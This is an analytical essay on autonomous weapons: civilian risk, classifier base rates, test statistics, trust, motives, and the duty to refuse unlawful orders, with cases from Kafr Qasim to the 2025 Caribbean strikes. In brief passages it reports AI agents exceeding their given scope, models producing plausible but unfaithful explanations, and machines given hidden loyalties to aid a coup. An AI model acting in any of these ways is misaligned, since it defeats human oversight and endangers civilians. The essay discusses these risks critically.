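The reply works well against anyone who demands perfection from machines but not from soldiers. But it treats a country's civilians as a single group, while Lenman's principle concerns each person. Suppose an all-human force would expose each of 1,000 villagers to a 1 in 100 chance of being killed, so that ten deaths are expected. A robot reduces the chance to 1 in 900 for 900 of them, but it tends to mistake a shepherd's staff for a rifle, so each of the 100 shepherds has a 1 in 20 chance of being killed. Expected deaths fall to six, and *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁ on average, but the shepherds are in the position of Lenman's minority.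 The comparison should therefore hold for each group that the weapon might treat differently, and showing this requires much more evidence.

Comparison with an all-human force also sets a low standard for a machine that replaces a brutal or careless army. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, and a buyer could write it into a contract, but it might ban a machine that would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers sent in its place. Both of Simpson and Müller's conditions also require measurements. They call it "a deep and difficult question" whether *r*₂ would be lower than *r*₁, and armed forces have counted civilian deaths too poorly to supply even *r*₁.

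### Which human, and which machine?

Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare these weapons with an unrealistic human soldier, one who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps emotions under control.

Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their mother, afraid for them, runs after them and shouts at them to stop. Human Rights Watch argues that a person would recognise her fear and the children's game, whereas a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. Heller agrees that people are better at recognising play, but he adds details to the example. The soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a friend die and is surrounded by fighting. The children are fifteen-year-old boys whose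 toy guns look real. This recruit may well shoot, even though he has the human understanding that the critics value.

Heller cites experiments that support this. Joshua Correll and colleagues showed people brief images of men holding guns or harmless objects, and the participants mistakenly "shot" unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole found that students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands, which is worrying because soldiers carry rifles.

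Heller is right that a human capacity for judgement does not guarantee good judgement, as these results show. But the results come from quick laboratory tasks, so they do not measure how often soldiers err in combat.

But Heller judges machines more leniently. To show that they recognise objects as well as people do, he cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, and a security product that recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Neither figure comes from a battlefield, so he is comparing an exhausted recruit with a machine working in much easier conditions.

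A fairer comparison would give soldiers and software the same military task. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, the American targeting software. It also reported that Maven's figure fell to around 30% in snow. The software may have improved a great deal since then. Heller mainly claims that machines will in time comply with the law better than soldiers, and results from 2024 cannot refute that forecast. But they do suggest that we should not infer battlefield accuracy from a catalogue of consumer goods.

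### What 95% accuracy means in a crowd

Even if a machine reached 95% in the field, the share of combatants among the people it picked out would depend heavily on who else was there.

Suppose a town has 100 combatants and 1,900 civilians, and a classifier labels 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 95 combatants, but it would also wrongly flag 95 civilians (5% of 1,900). If an army attacked everyone flagged, half the people it attacked would be civilians.

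The classifier performs as advertised, but the town has so many civilians that a small share of them is as many people as nearly all of the combatants. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide here, because a program that labelled everyone a civilian would also be right 95% of the time.

If half of the 2,000 people were combatants, the same classifier would flag 950 combatants and 50 civilians, so only 5% of those flagged would be civilians. In a trench that held only enemy soldiers, it could not flag a civilian.

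One strict standard would allow the classifier to flag only one civilian for every 100 combatants in the town, the ratio that Simpson and Müller use as an illustration. To meet it, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 civilian in 2,000, so it would have to be right about civilians 99.95% of the time.

If a second check were also 95% accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would clear all but about five of the 95 wrongly flagged civilians, but it would also wrongly clear about five of the combatants. If both checks relied on the same drone video, however, they could make the same mistake, as Ramos's observers may have done at Khowst.

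The same arithmetic applies to people. Heller describes a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which a commander learns that three enemy officials are travelling in a white Jeep with a black roof. He sends a drone to destroy such a Jeep and kills civilians, because most cars in the area fit the description. Psychologists call this mistake neglect of the *base rate*, meaning how common something is in the population. Even when a possible target matches a description perfectly, a person or a machine may have little reason to think it is the right one.

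### How many tests are enough?

A tester who wants to show that a weapon rarely fails can run many trials and count the failures. Suppose the weapon fails in a proportion *p* of cases and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Now find the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

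(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small values of *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three". After *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim of less than 1 failure in 100, and a claim of less than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If the weapon fails once during testing, the 1 in 1,000 claim takes about 4,700 trials.

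"95% confidence" here means that a weapon whose true failure rate was 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of being safe.

For the town, the tester would have to show that the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 civilian in 2,000. This would mean testing it on about 6,000 civilians who resemble the people of the town, without it flagging any of them. By the same method, the twelve successful controls that NATO requires of a joint terminal attack controller would show only that the controller's failure rate is below about 22%. Evaluators assume that people have understood the task, but anyone who wanted to certify a machine on twelve trials would have to show that it had.

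### When the battlefield differs from the test

Heller would rely on such testing. He follows the engineer M. L. Cummings in preferring "meaningful human certification" to control during battle. People would choose lawful targets and confirm beforehand that the weapon can handle the mission at least as well as soldiers. They could do this rested and unhurried, which is an advantage over the recruit with the rifle. But they would have to predict the conditions of the battle, which the recruit can observe directly.

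The rule of three assumes that each trial is a random draw from the situations in which the weapon will fight. A change of environment breaks this assumption. Three thousand clean trials in a dry desert are weak evidence that a weapon will work in a snowy forest, and 3,000 frames from one video may amount to little more than one trial. If a weapon must work in ten different settings, and results in one can't be used to predict results in the others, the tester needs 3,000 clean trials in each, or 30,000 in total. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons published between 2013 and 2023, and they describe recognition systems as "brittle", meaning that they can struggle with tasks only slightly different from those they were designed for. Simulation makes it easier to run extra trials, but the tester then has to show that the simulation resembles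 the battlefield.

An enemy who deceives causes a different problem. A pattern of paint that makes the weapon mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher might come up once in 1,000 test trials, but an enemy who discovers it can use it every day. Simpson and Müller accept that combatants would quickly learn which camouflage and tactics worked, but they do not think this undermines their case. Heller points out that combatants have fooled soldiers by posing as civilians for centuries. But soldiers differ from one another, while a trick that works against one copy of a program will probably work against all of them.

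Test results may not hold after a software update, because the agent that will fight is no longer the one that was tested. An update might correct the error with the ambulance and introduce another with school buses. Repeating 3,000 trials after every update would be safest, but armed forces that need to counter a new enemy tactic within days could not wait. They would have to use evidence about what the update changed to argue that the old results still apply.

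*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), an article in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, argues that a weapon's reliability can be judged only for a given task, place and user. A rifle that works perfectly in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, but less often if a trained marine keeps clearing out the sand. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radio emissions, generally heads for the strongest source within its search area and cannot tell a military source from a civilian one. If a commander fires it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, the missile has behaved predictably, and the article attributes the hit to the commander's negligence.

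The same classifier is far more dangerous in the town than in a trench, which supports the point about context. The article is also right that the useful comparison is between people with autonomous weapons and people with conventional ones. Simpson and Müller define *r*₁ and *r*₂ this way, as risks from whole forces.

Yet the emphasis on users could become an excuse. If every bad outcome is blamed on the user's incompetence, no result can count against the weapon. Tate (2021) avoids this problem in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. Tate defines a trustworthy system as one that dependably does its job when used correctly, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and is dependably used correctly by the people meant to work with it. A missile that ordinary crews often misuse would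 therefore not be trustworthy, even if experts use it well.

Tate gives a medical example of how far tests can mislead. Software for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinics, it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients fared worse, perhaps because doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Soldiers on a test range also know they are being tested, so they may behave differently too.

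Tate's remedy is an *assurance case*, a set of explicit arguments, each with its evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. For the classifier, it would have to state how many civilians the testers expected in the area, how they chose the trials, which version they tested and who operated it. An official could then ask whether those conditions still held, and so identify the sources of uncertainty, even though the uncertainty would remain. Tate thinks that for the foreseeable future armed forces must either field systems without knowing how trustworthy they are or limit them to uses supported by good evidence.

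### When nobody can count the errors

All these calculations assume that someone can tell afterwards whether the agent was right. For distinction, this is often possible in principle, because a person either was or was not a uniformed soldier, and investigators can sometimes find out. Heller argues that much of distinction depends on visible facts such as uniforms, raised hands and white flags. Some cases are harder, especially those of civilians who may be taking a direct part in the fighting, but testers can at least build a large set of cases on which lawyers agree.

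Proportionality judgments can be checked only in part. Investigators can compare the expected civilian harm with the actual harm, as they did in Mosul. The military advantage is harder to measure, because it depends partly on what the enemy would otherwise have done. No later evidence can settle whether four civilian deaths were too many for one destroyed tank.

Experts disagree about whether attacks are proportionate. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal on NATO's bombing campaign thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to weigh military advantage against civilian injury in the same way. It added that commanders with different backgrounds would not always agree in close cases either. In *Unreliable Protection*, Daniel Statman and colleagues (2020) asked experts about hypothetical attacks and found that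 the experts' judgements of proportionality diverged widely.

If engineers train a machine on officers' decisions, its "accuracy" will only measure how often it agrees with those officers. A machine that agreed with American colonels 90% of the time might agree with human rights lawyers much less often, and no test could show which figure was its true accuracy. Testers can still look for inconsistency, although a perfectly consistent machine could accept far too many deaths. For example, a machine would plainly be wrong if it approved an attack expected to kill ten civilians but rejected the same attack when it was expected to kill five.

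Cools and Maathuis report that there is no practical way to reproduce the qualitative judgements that proportionality requires. Heller largely accepts this for complicated settings, but argues that soldiers are no better at these judgements and that armies merely assume they are. He may be right, but if nobody can measure the error rate of either soldiers or machines, nobody can show that the machines' rate is lower.

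Heller also expects precise weapons to make the problem smaller. He imagines a tiny drone that kills one person with a few grams of explosive, and says that attacks with it on military targets would always be proportionate because the expected civilian harm would be zero. This holds only if the drone has identified the right person. In the town of 2,000, it would still kill 95 civilians by mistake.

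The problem nearly disappears where there are hardly any civilians. Simpson and Müller suggest that their conditions would be easiest for autonomous weapons to meet in air-to-air combat, in underwater warfare and on nearly uninhabited land. Attacks on submarines in the open ocean rarely require weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and few of the objects a weapon might mistake for a submarine have people inside.

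## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose a fighter alone on a roof aims a rocket launcher at a convoy. In one case a soldier shoots him, and in another an autonomous weapon does. Both attacks are lawful and kill nobody else, and an investigator who saw only the results could not tell them apart.

Good test results could justify relying on the weapon to make that shot in conditions like those of the tests. Several philosophers think a soldier can deserve something more than reliance, and that no such weapon can. They disagree about what this is and whether it matters to anyone but the soldier.

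### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Roff and Danks consider the troops who would have to fight beside an autonomous weapon. Their slides on the same argument, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish "thin" from "thick" trust. Thin trust requires knowing what something will do, and it works only in familiar conditions. Thick trust requires knowing why it will do it, which helps in new conditions too.

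Soldiers need only thin trust in a truck or a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation they will meet. A soldier who knows that a comrade would never abandon the wounded can predict what the comrade will do in an ambush that neither has trained for.

Roff and Danks consider a weapon that responds to changes in its surroundings and makes plans beyond its immediate goal. Such a weapon might do something new even in a familiar place, so soldiers could not have thin trust in it. They could hardly have thick trust either, because they would not know why it acted as it did, and the usual explanations in terms of beliefs and desires might not apply. Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for the near future, soldiers will trust a weapon less the more autonomous it is.

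They propose three changes, and suspect that armed forces may need all of them. A specialist could work with one weapon until he or she knew its dispositions, as a dog handler does with a dog. The whole unit could train with it, at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Roff adds that even the best system will not work as intended if the organisation's culture and training do not suit it.

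The comparison with dogs is good because a handler cannot ask a dog for its reasons and must learn its dispositions by watching it. But a machine's software can be updated overnight, which could make much of its handler's experience worthless. Until an update, that experience would apply to every copy of the same version, whereas each dog is different.

It is possible to know an agent's dispositions without trusting it. An intelligence officer may understand an enemy commander's values well enough to predict his next move and still not trust him at all. What Roff and Danks call thick trust makes an agent more predictable in new situations, but it does not establish that the agent has any commitment to the people who depend on it.

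### Whom could a villager trust?

The philosopher Thomas Simpson, who later wrote with Müller about the risks of autonomous weapons, raised the question of commitment in 2011. He was writing about counter-insurgency, in which an army fights opponents who hide among civilians and needs the civilians' help. A villager might know where insurgents have buried a bomb. If she tells a patrol and the insurgents find out, they may kill her. She needs the patrol to take her safety into account afterwards, in circumstances that neither she nor the patrol can foresee.

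Simpson argues that the most important kinds of trust depend on good character, meaning a stable disposition to value certain things and the competence to act sensibly on those values. He thinks it would be irrational to trust a robot in this way, because it would follow its rules even when a person could see that the result was perverse. Giving robots good motives would not solve the problem, because people would then care about the robots and hold them responsible, and sending them to war would no longer be easier to justify morally than sending soldiers.

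He adds that an army of robots would make the government that sent it look uncommitted. A government that risks no soldiers can easily leave, and the villager would then have to live with the insurgents.

Carol Lord published two replies in 2019. The first is that civilians can trust a force without judging its soldiers' character, which is hard to observe. Soldiers act under orders and may face punishment, so civilians cannot tell whether a considerate soldier is decent or just well supervised. Lord compares this to trusting a mechanic, who has obligations because of his job and good reason to meet them, whatever his character. Her second reply is that civilians might interpret a robot force in several ways. If no soldiers were dying, voters at home might tolerate a longer stay. Civilians who thought robots more competent might even resent a government that did not send them. Lord concedes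 that this is speculative, and so is Simpson's view of how civilians would react.

The first reply seems right about soldiers but weaker about robots. The mechanic knows about his obligations and can choose to meet them. If the patrol consists of robots, the army, not the robots, has obligations to the villager. She could trust the army and rely on its robots, as an airline passenger trusts the airline and relies on the autopilot. That may be enough for Lord to show that robot forces could be effective, but it does not refute Simpson's claim about the robots themselves.

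Civilians might also prefer robots without trusting them. Some writers report that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were more destructive. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, replies that someone who must choose between two threats to her life does not meaningfully consent to either.

### Does the reason for firing matter?

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, so no program can reproduce it. If so, machines will behave worse than good soldiers in some situations, and testers could look for such failures.

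The second objection would apply even to a machine that behaved perfectly. An agent acts for a reason only if it treats something as a reason, perhaps by believing that it counts in favour of the action. Purves and colleagues hold that machines have no such attitudes, so the weapon that shot the man on the roof did the right thing for no reason. They compare it with a sociopath who feels nothing about killing, and with a racist who enlists to kill people he hates. Sending either man would be wrong in some way, even if he attacked only lawful targets.

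A conscript who shoots the man on the roof because he hates the man's people fails this test just as the machine does. Purves and colleagues accept that armies cannot screen out every such soldier, but they distinguish this from a policy of deploying large numbers of them. The distinction is fair, though a government that conscripts thousands of frightened teenagers also has a good idea of what their state of mind will be when they fire.

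Fear is a more complicated motive than hatred. A frightened conscript fears the fighter's rocket, which is also part of what justifies shooting him. If the fighter had thrown down the launcher and raised his hands, the conscript's fear might have passed and he might have held his fire, while a conscript who hated the fighter might have shot him anyway. So although their motives made no difference to this strike, they could greatly affect what each conscript does in the next one.

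Motives can also restrain soldiers where the law does not. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells a story from Paul Scharre, an American writer and former soldier. An Afghan girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not target her, but a weapon programmed to attack anyone taking part in the fighting might have done so, perhaps lawfully.

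Motive therefore matters as evidence of what an agent will do. Testers can look for such evidence in a machine by checking whether it holds fire when someone drops a launcher or when the person with the radio is a child. They cannot check every case, so a person's good motives remain a valuable safeguard in the untested ones.

If a machine behaved well in every case, it is less clear why its lack of motives should matter. Purves and colleagues say this lack would still count against using the machine, but that other considerations could outweigh it, such as the machine making significantly fewer mistakes. The objection could therefore be a reason to choose a soldier over a machine that was about equally good, but not over a much better one. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain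 why it should matter so much whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. The examples of the sociopath and the racist may not help much, because it is hard to imagine either man without suspecting that he will eventually do something terrible.

### What is owed to the man on the roof?

Sparrow's earlier argument, which Simpson and Müller tried to answer, was about responsibility. He bases a different objection on the rights of the person killed. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that we must treat people as persons even when we fight them. A soldier who asks whether the man on the roof is really a fighter, or is trying to surrender, acknowledges that he might have a right not to be shot. If a machine makes the decision, no person stands in that relationship to him.

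Sparrow recognises that this assumes the machine does the killing. If the machine is only a tool, the relationship is between the man on the roof and the officer who launched the weapon. That officer may not know whom it will kill, but someone who lays a mine or fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away usually does not know either.

Sparrow therefore relies on a weaker argument, that what counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He interprets this hostility as a widespread belief that killing people by robot treats them like vermin, and he thinks it justifies trying to ban the weapons.

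The weakness of this argument is that it would lose force if people got used to autonomous weapons, even though the weapons and their victims had not changed. The conscript who kills from hatred also shows contempt for the man on the roof, more obviously than a machine could. If holding lethal authority requires respect, the conscript does not qualify.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, argued in 2012 that the authority to start using lethal force cannot legitimately pass to an automated process, however well it performs. He drew on the example of a court, where a defendant has the right to question whether a rule fits the case, and to have that challenge heard by someone who can understand it. In his view, distinction likewise involves more than sorting people into fighters and civilians, because someone must consider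 a person's life before taking it. If a machine could sort people better than any soldier, he thought it should advise a soldier.

But the soldier doesn't give the man on the roof a hearing either. The law of war generally lets her shoot an enemy fighter without warning, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Asaro's argument seems stronger when civilians are nearby, because someone must weigh their lives against the value of the attack.

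A conscript who fires in panic does not consider anyone's life, so he seems to fail Asaro's test too. Asaro would agree, since he requires that the person deciding have enough time, training and information, and he warns against turning the allowances we make for people under stress into a standard for machines. His position is consistent, but it implies that many killings by soldiers do not meet his requirements for a legitimate decision.

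### Weapons that do not reconsider

In *Fire and Forget*, MacIntosh (2021) rejects the idea that a human must always make the final decision. He wants "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing should happen, whether a person or a machine brings it about. A good robot would be better than a bad human by that standard.

He describes several cases in which reconsidering would make matters worse:

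- An officer may see most clearly what to do at the moment of launch, and expect confusion or temptation to cloud the decision later.
- A radio link that allows an officer to recall a weapon may also allow an enemy to take it over.
- If several operators launch drones together, each may recall his own on finding that it is likely to be the one that kills. The mission may then fail, or the last operator may bear the guilt alone.

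MacIntosh also points out that nobody can stop a bullet just before it hits someone to reconsider, so a rule that required this would ban guns. He still wants officers to consider new facts. Learning that many more people will die than expected is a reason to recall the weapon, but horror that the officer foresaw when deciding to launch it is not.

He answers the dignity objection with cases too. Villagers whose only defence against Islamic State was an automatic sentry gun would surely switch it on. Some people might find death by machine easier to bear, because no person would be there to refuse them mercy.

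These arguments assume, as MacIntosh states openly, that the person launching the weapon is rational, has morally acceptable goals and uses the best available information. They also depend on how well that person can predict what will happen next. Suppose the weapon takes ten minutes to reach the roof, and by then the fighter has left and a woman is hanging out washing. A weapon aimed at the roof would kill her, though it might not if someone had foreseen the need to make it check for a launcher first. A soldier on the spot would probably notice the change without such preparation.

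The case for a final human look at the target can also be overstated. In Mosul, another look at the snipers would not have saved the 105 civilians, because the attackers could not see who was on the lower floors.

If a weapon only carries out a fixed plan, its users need to rely on the weapon and trust the person who launches it. MacIntosh, however, imagines giving the decisions themselves to a "morally discerning but morally conscienceless machine", to spare commanders the psychological damage of making them. Soldiers would then have to know which moral standards the machine applied, the problem Roff and Danks described. A conscience may also stop a commander from making the decision too easily.

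### How sure is the agent?

Devitt proposes that autonomous systems should represent how well justified their beliefs are and communicate this to their users. She does not present this as an argument for or against autonomous weapons. She starts from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A soldier may see doctors from Médecins Sans Frontières helping a man and conclude that he is a civilian. Even if the belief is true, it is not justified, because the organisation also treats fighters.

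Devitt would set different standards for different actions. A drone could navigate on beliefs that were merely probable, but it would need much better grounds to attack a person. If it normally identified targets with a camera, an intelligence feed and a human operator, and the enemy cut its communications, it would have only the camera. That might not be enough to justify an attack, and the drone might have to withdraw.

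The earlier town example shows how hard it is to report confidence correctly. Half the people the 95%-accurate classifier flagged were civilians, so it should report only 50% confidence that a flagged person is a combatant. A flag is 19 times as likely for a combatant as for a civilian (95% against 5%), so a second flag from an independent source would raise the odds from even to 19 to 1, or 95%. A third independent flag would raise them to 361 to 1, or about 99.7%.

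A commander who required 99% confidence would therefore have to wait for the third source. But the calculation also depends on knowing how many combatants are in the town. If most of them left last night, the system's confidence figure will be too high, even though it is given to one decimal place.

Devitt's proposal distinguishes between strikes on the roof that have the same outcome. A conscript who assumes that every man in the district is a fighter is right about this one only by luck. A weapon that has identified the launcher with two independent sensors has better grounds, and testers can check how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A machine could meet Devitt's condition better than many soldiers do. But the girl with the radio was helping the Taliban, so greater confidence about her role would not have given a weapon a reason to spare her.

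### Machines that state their reasons

Roff and Danks, Simpson, and Asaro wrote before there were language-model agents, programs that can follow instructions in ordinary language, use tools and carry out tasks with many steps. Such agents can state reasons for what they do, and developers can train them towards values such as honesty or care for civilians, so the old picture of a robot blindly applying a few fixed rules does not fit them well.

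This helps with some of the objections. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that machines that are both generally intelligent and good would have to make their own moral judgements. If good character requires only stable values and the competence to act on them, as Simpson's definition suggests, training might eventually produce something close to it. Lord had already noted that, on the least demanding reading of that definition, robots programmed with a few values might qualify. Purves and colleagues could still deny that a model treats anything as a reason, because training it to talk about reasons does not show that it has the attitudes they require.

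Stated reasons would also help soldiers understand an agent's decisions, but only if they described what had actually affected those decisions. A model trained to give explanations that people find convincing might produce one for almost any decision, as people do when they rationalise. Testers can check the reasons by changing the scene. If an agent's stated reason for holding fire is that a child was on the roof, they can remove the child and see whether it fires, then put the child back, change only the colour of the wall, and see whether it still holds fire. If its decisions remain consistent with its stated reasons through many such changes, soldiers have some basis for predicting what it will do in a new situation.

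The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that, because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, they should be able to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. A language model can already apologise. But an apology between people is worth little unless the person then behaves differently, and a model's apology may not change how it handles the next case.

Fluent apologies and explanations could also lead people to trust a machine too much. Lord recalls the early chatbot ELIZA, which did little more than turn users' phrases back to them. Its creator found his secretary confiding sensitive personal information to it. Soldiers who spend months with an agent that explains itself well may forget how little they know about its values.

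Leading models in 2026 still sometimes exceeded the scope they were given. Delegated authority has limits, so a commander cannot safely give it to such an agent by relying on the agent's instructions or stated values. Some soldiers in Iraq also "modified" their rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and armies try to prevent this with supervision and punishment. With a machine, the commander would need limits that hold even if the software gets its orders wrong, such as a small supply of fuel and ammunition, or a physical lock the agent cannot open.

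## Must a trustworthy agent be able to refuse an order?

A lock or a small fuel tank can keep a weapon from exceeding its orders, but it can't prevent a crime when the order itself is criminal. Commanders need agents who obey, because an army can't fight if each platoon decides for itself whether to take part. The people those agents could be ordered to kill need them to refuse to carry out a massacre, whoever orders it. Armed forces expect both from the same soldier, and under the law, whether the soldier should obey or refuse depends on how obvious the crime is.

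### The black flag

On 29 October 1956, as Israel went to war with Egypt, the Israeli army moved the evening curfew earlier in several Arab villages inside Israel. Major Shmuel Malinki, a Border Police battalion commander, told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after five o'clock. One of them asked about villagers who were still at work and could not have heard of the change. Malinki answered with an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them". At Kafr Qasim, Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan's platoon stopped people on their way home and killed nearly fifty of them, most of them women and children. In neighbouring villages, most officers with the same order let late workers go home.

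In 1958 a military court convicted Malinki, Dahan and six others. Soldiers must normally obey orders, so Judge Benjamin Halevy had to explain why men who had done so deserved punishment. He distinguished *manifestly* unlawful orders from other unlawful orders. If only a lawyer would see that an order is unlawful, the soldier should obey it, and the law will excuse him. But he must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, which has a "black flag" flying over it as a warning that any ordinary person would recognise.

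Article 33 of the 1998 Statute of the International Criminal Court uses the same idea. A person who commits a crime under orders is guilty unless all three conditions hold: the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The article limits obedience as a defence but does not require anyone to refuse an order. The United States has not joined the court, but its military law denies the defence to soldiers if they knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

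The rule leaves many bad orders in force. A hypothetical example shows why armies accept this. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 orders are criminal. Soldiers who refused every order that looked doubtful might stop 9 of the 10, but if they also refused 1% of lawful orders, they would wrongly refuse about 100. More than 90% of their refusals would be mistakes, and some of these would lead to deaths. Soldiers who refused only flagrantly criminal orders might stop 5 of the 10 and wrongly refuse one lawful order. Whether this is a better outcome depends on how much harm the four additional criminal orders would do.

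Soldiers also seldom know enough to judge whether an order is lawful. The crews who bombed Hawija saw a building that others had identified and approved as a target. The order was not manifestly unlawful, so the rule that soldiers must refuse such orders did nothing for the people living around the factory. The rule hardly protects civilians at all from careless or misinformed commanders, though it does protect them from commanders who want to murder them.

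### The second strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the US government said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. It was the first in a series of attacks that had killed more than 100 people by the end of that year.

The government does not dispute the basic facts. The first strike left two men alive on the wreckage. About 40 minutes later, a second strike killed them, bringing the death toll to 11. Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered the second strike, using authority that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had delegated to him.

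Accounts differ on what Hegseth told Bradley. In November 2025 the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everybody on board, and that Bradley had ordered the second strike to comply with it. Hegseth called the reporting false and said he had left before the second strike. Bradley told members of Congress in December that he had received no such order. Some of those members then watched the video and described it in opposite ways. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said he saw two men trying to right a boat full of drugs so they could continue. Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said he saw two men in distress on a wreck that could not move. Hegseth declined to publish the full recording.

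President Trump told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which his administration had designated as terrorist organisations. On this view, the cartels' boats and crews were lawful targets. Officials said the second strike was meant to destroy the boat, which might still have held cocaine that other traffickers could recover. Many specialists in the law of war reject the claim of armed conflict. They argue that smuggling is a crime and not an armed attack, that there was no war, and that all the strikes were therefore unlawful killings.

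A drone operator can hardly settle whether a state is at war with a cartel. Government lawyers had approved the strikes, and Halevy left questions of this kind to legal experts. The manifest-illegality rule would probably have required the operator to obey the order for the first strike.

The second strike is different, because the Pentagon's manual on the law of war uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. In 1921 a German court convicted two submarine officers of taking part in an attack on the lifeboats of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. If Himes described the video accurately, the people who received Bradley's order should have refused it. If Cotton did, whether they should have refused is at least arguable, although two men on an overturned hull do not seem to me much of a threat. So even a rule limited to obvious crimes depends on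 people agreeing about what they see.

The duty to refuse became a political dispute shortly before the *Post*'s report, when six Democratic members of Congress, all of whom had served in the military or the intelligence agencies, reminded troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious. The six restated existing law but didn't name an order, so each soldier had to guess which orders they meant.

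### Agents that follow the law

A soldier may refuse an order out of conscience or fear of prison. A machine has no fear of prison, so it can refuse an order only if its designers make it able to.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should refuse orders to break the law. They discuss AI agents in general, meaning systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, rather than weapons in particular. They begin with the ordinary law of principal and agent. An employee whose boss orders a fraud still has a duty not to commit it, which keeps the boss from profiting by having someone else break the law. They call an AI agent without such a duty a henchman, loyal to its principal and willing to commit crimes for him. They therefore want developers to build agents that refuse illegal acts. *The Law-Following AI Framework*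 (2025) restates the proposal and says agents should refuse even when such acts would serve the principal's interests.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments entrust AI agents with official power, someone should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. On this view, the ability to refuse is a qualification for the job, like a controller's test score.

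One difficulty is that the law of war relies heavily on concepts such as intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that these do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems. The same bomb may be a lawful attack if it is meant to kill a sniper, or murder if it is meant to kill the family downstairs. Designers could avoid some of this difficulty by asking whether the act would be a crime if a person did it knowing what the machine knows, which is easy to answer for an order to shoot farm workers on their way home.

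The first strike on the boat is a much harder case. A machine that treated the government's legal opinion as the law would have fired, while one that relied on its own reading of the law might have refused, overruling an elected government's lawyers on whether the country was at war. Designers cannot tell from the rule "follow the law" which of these machines to build. A machine that refused only manifestly illegal orders would avoid most such conflicts, but it would also carry out most of the orders that soldiers are now expected to obey and courts later condemn.

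### Soldiers as a check on their own government

The case for building in refusal is strongest when an order targets the state's own population. Someone who wants to seize power by force needs many people to cooperate, and they may refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, officers of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check. A leader with enough obedient machines would not need to persuade soldiers, and a developer might give the machines a hidden loyalty.

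The ability to refuse protects against a coup partly because many units can refuse independently. Suppose a coup needs 20 units, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that none refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the units are machines running the same software, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance that none refuses rises to about 90%.

Real soldiers watch what their comrades do, so their decisions are not independent, and armies have carried out many coups and massacres with little refusal. The human check is therefore weaker than the calculation suggests. Still, partial refusal has some value. The officers in the villages around Kafr Qasim did not stop Dahan, but the workers they let through survived.

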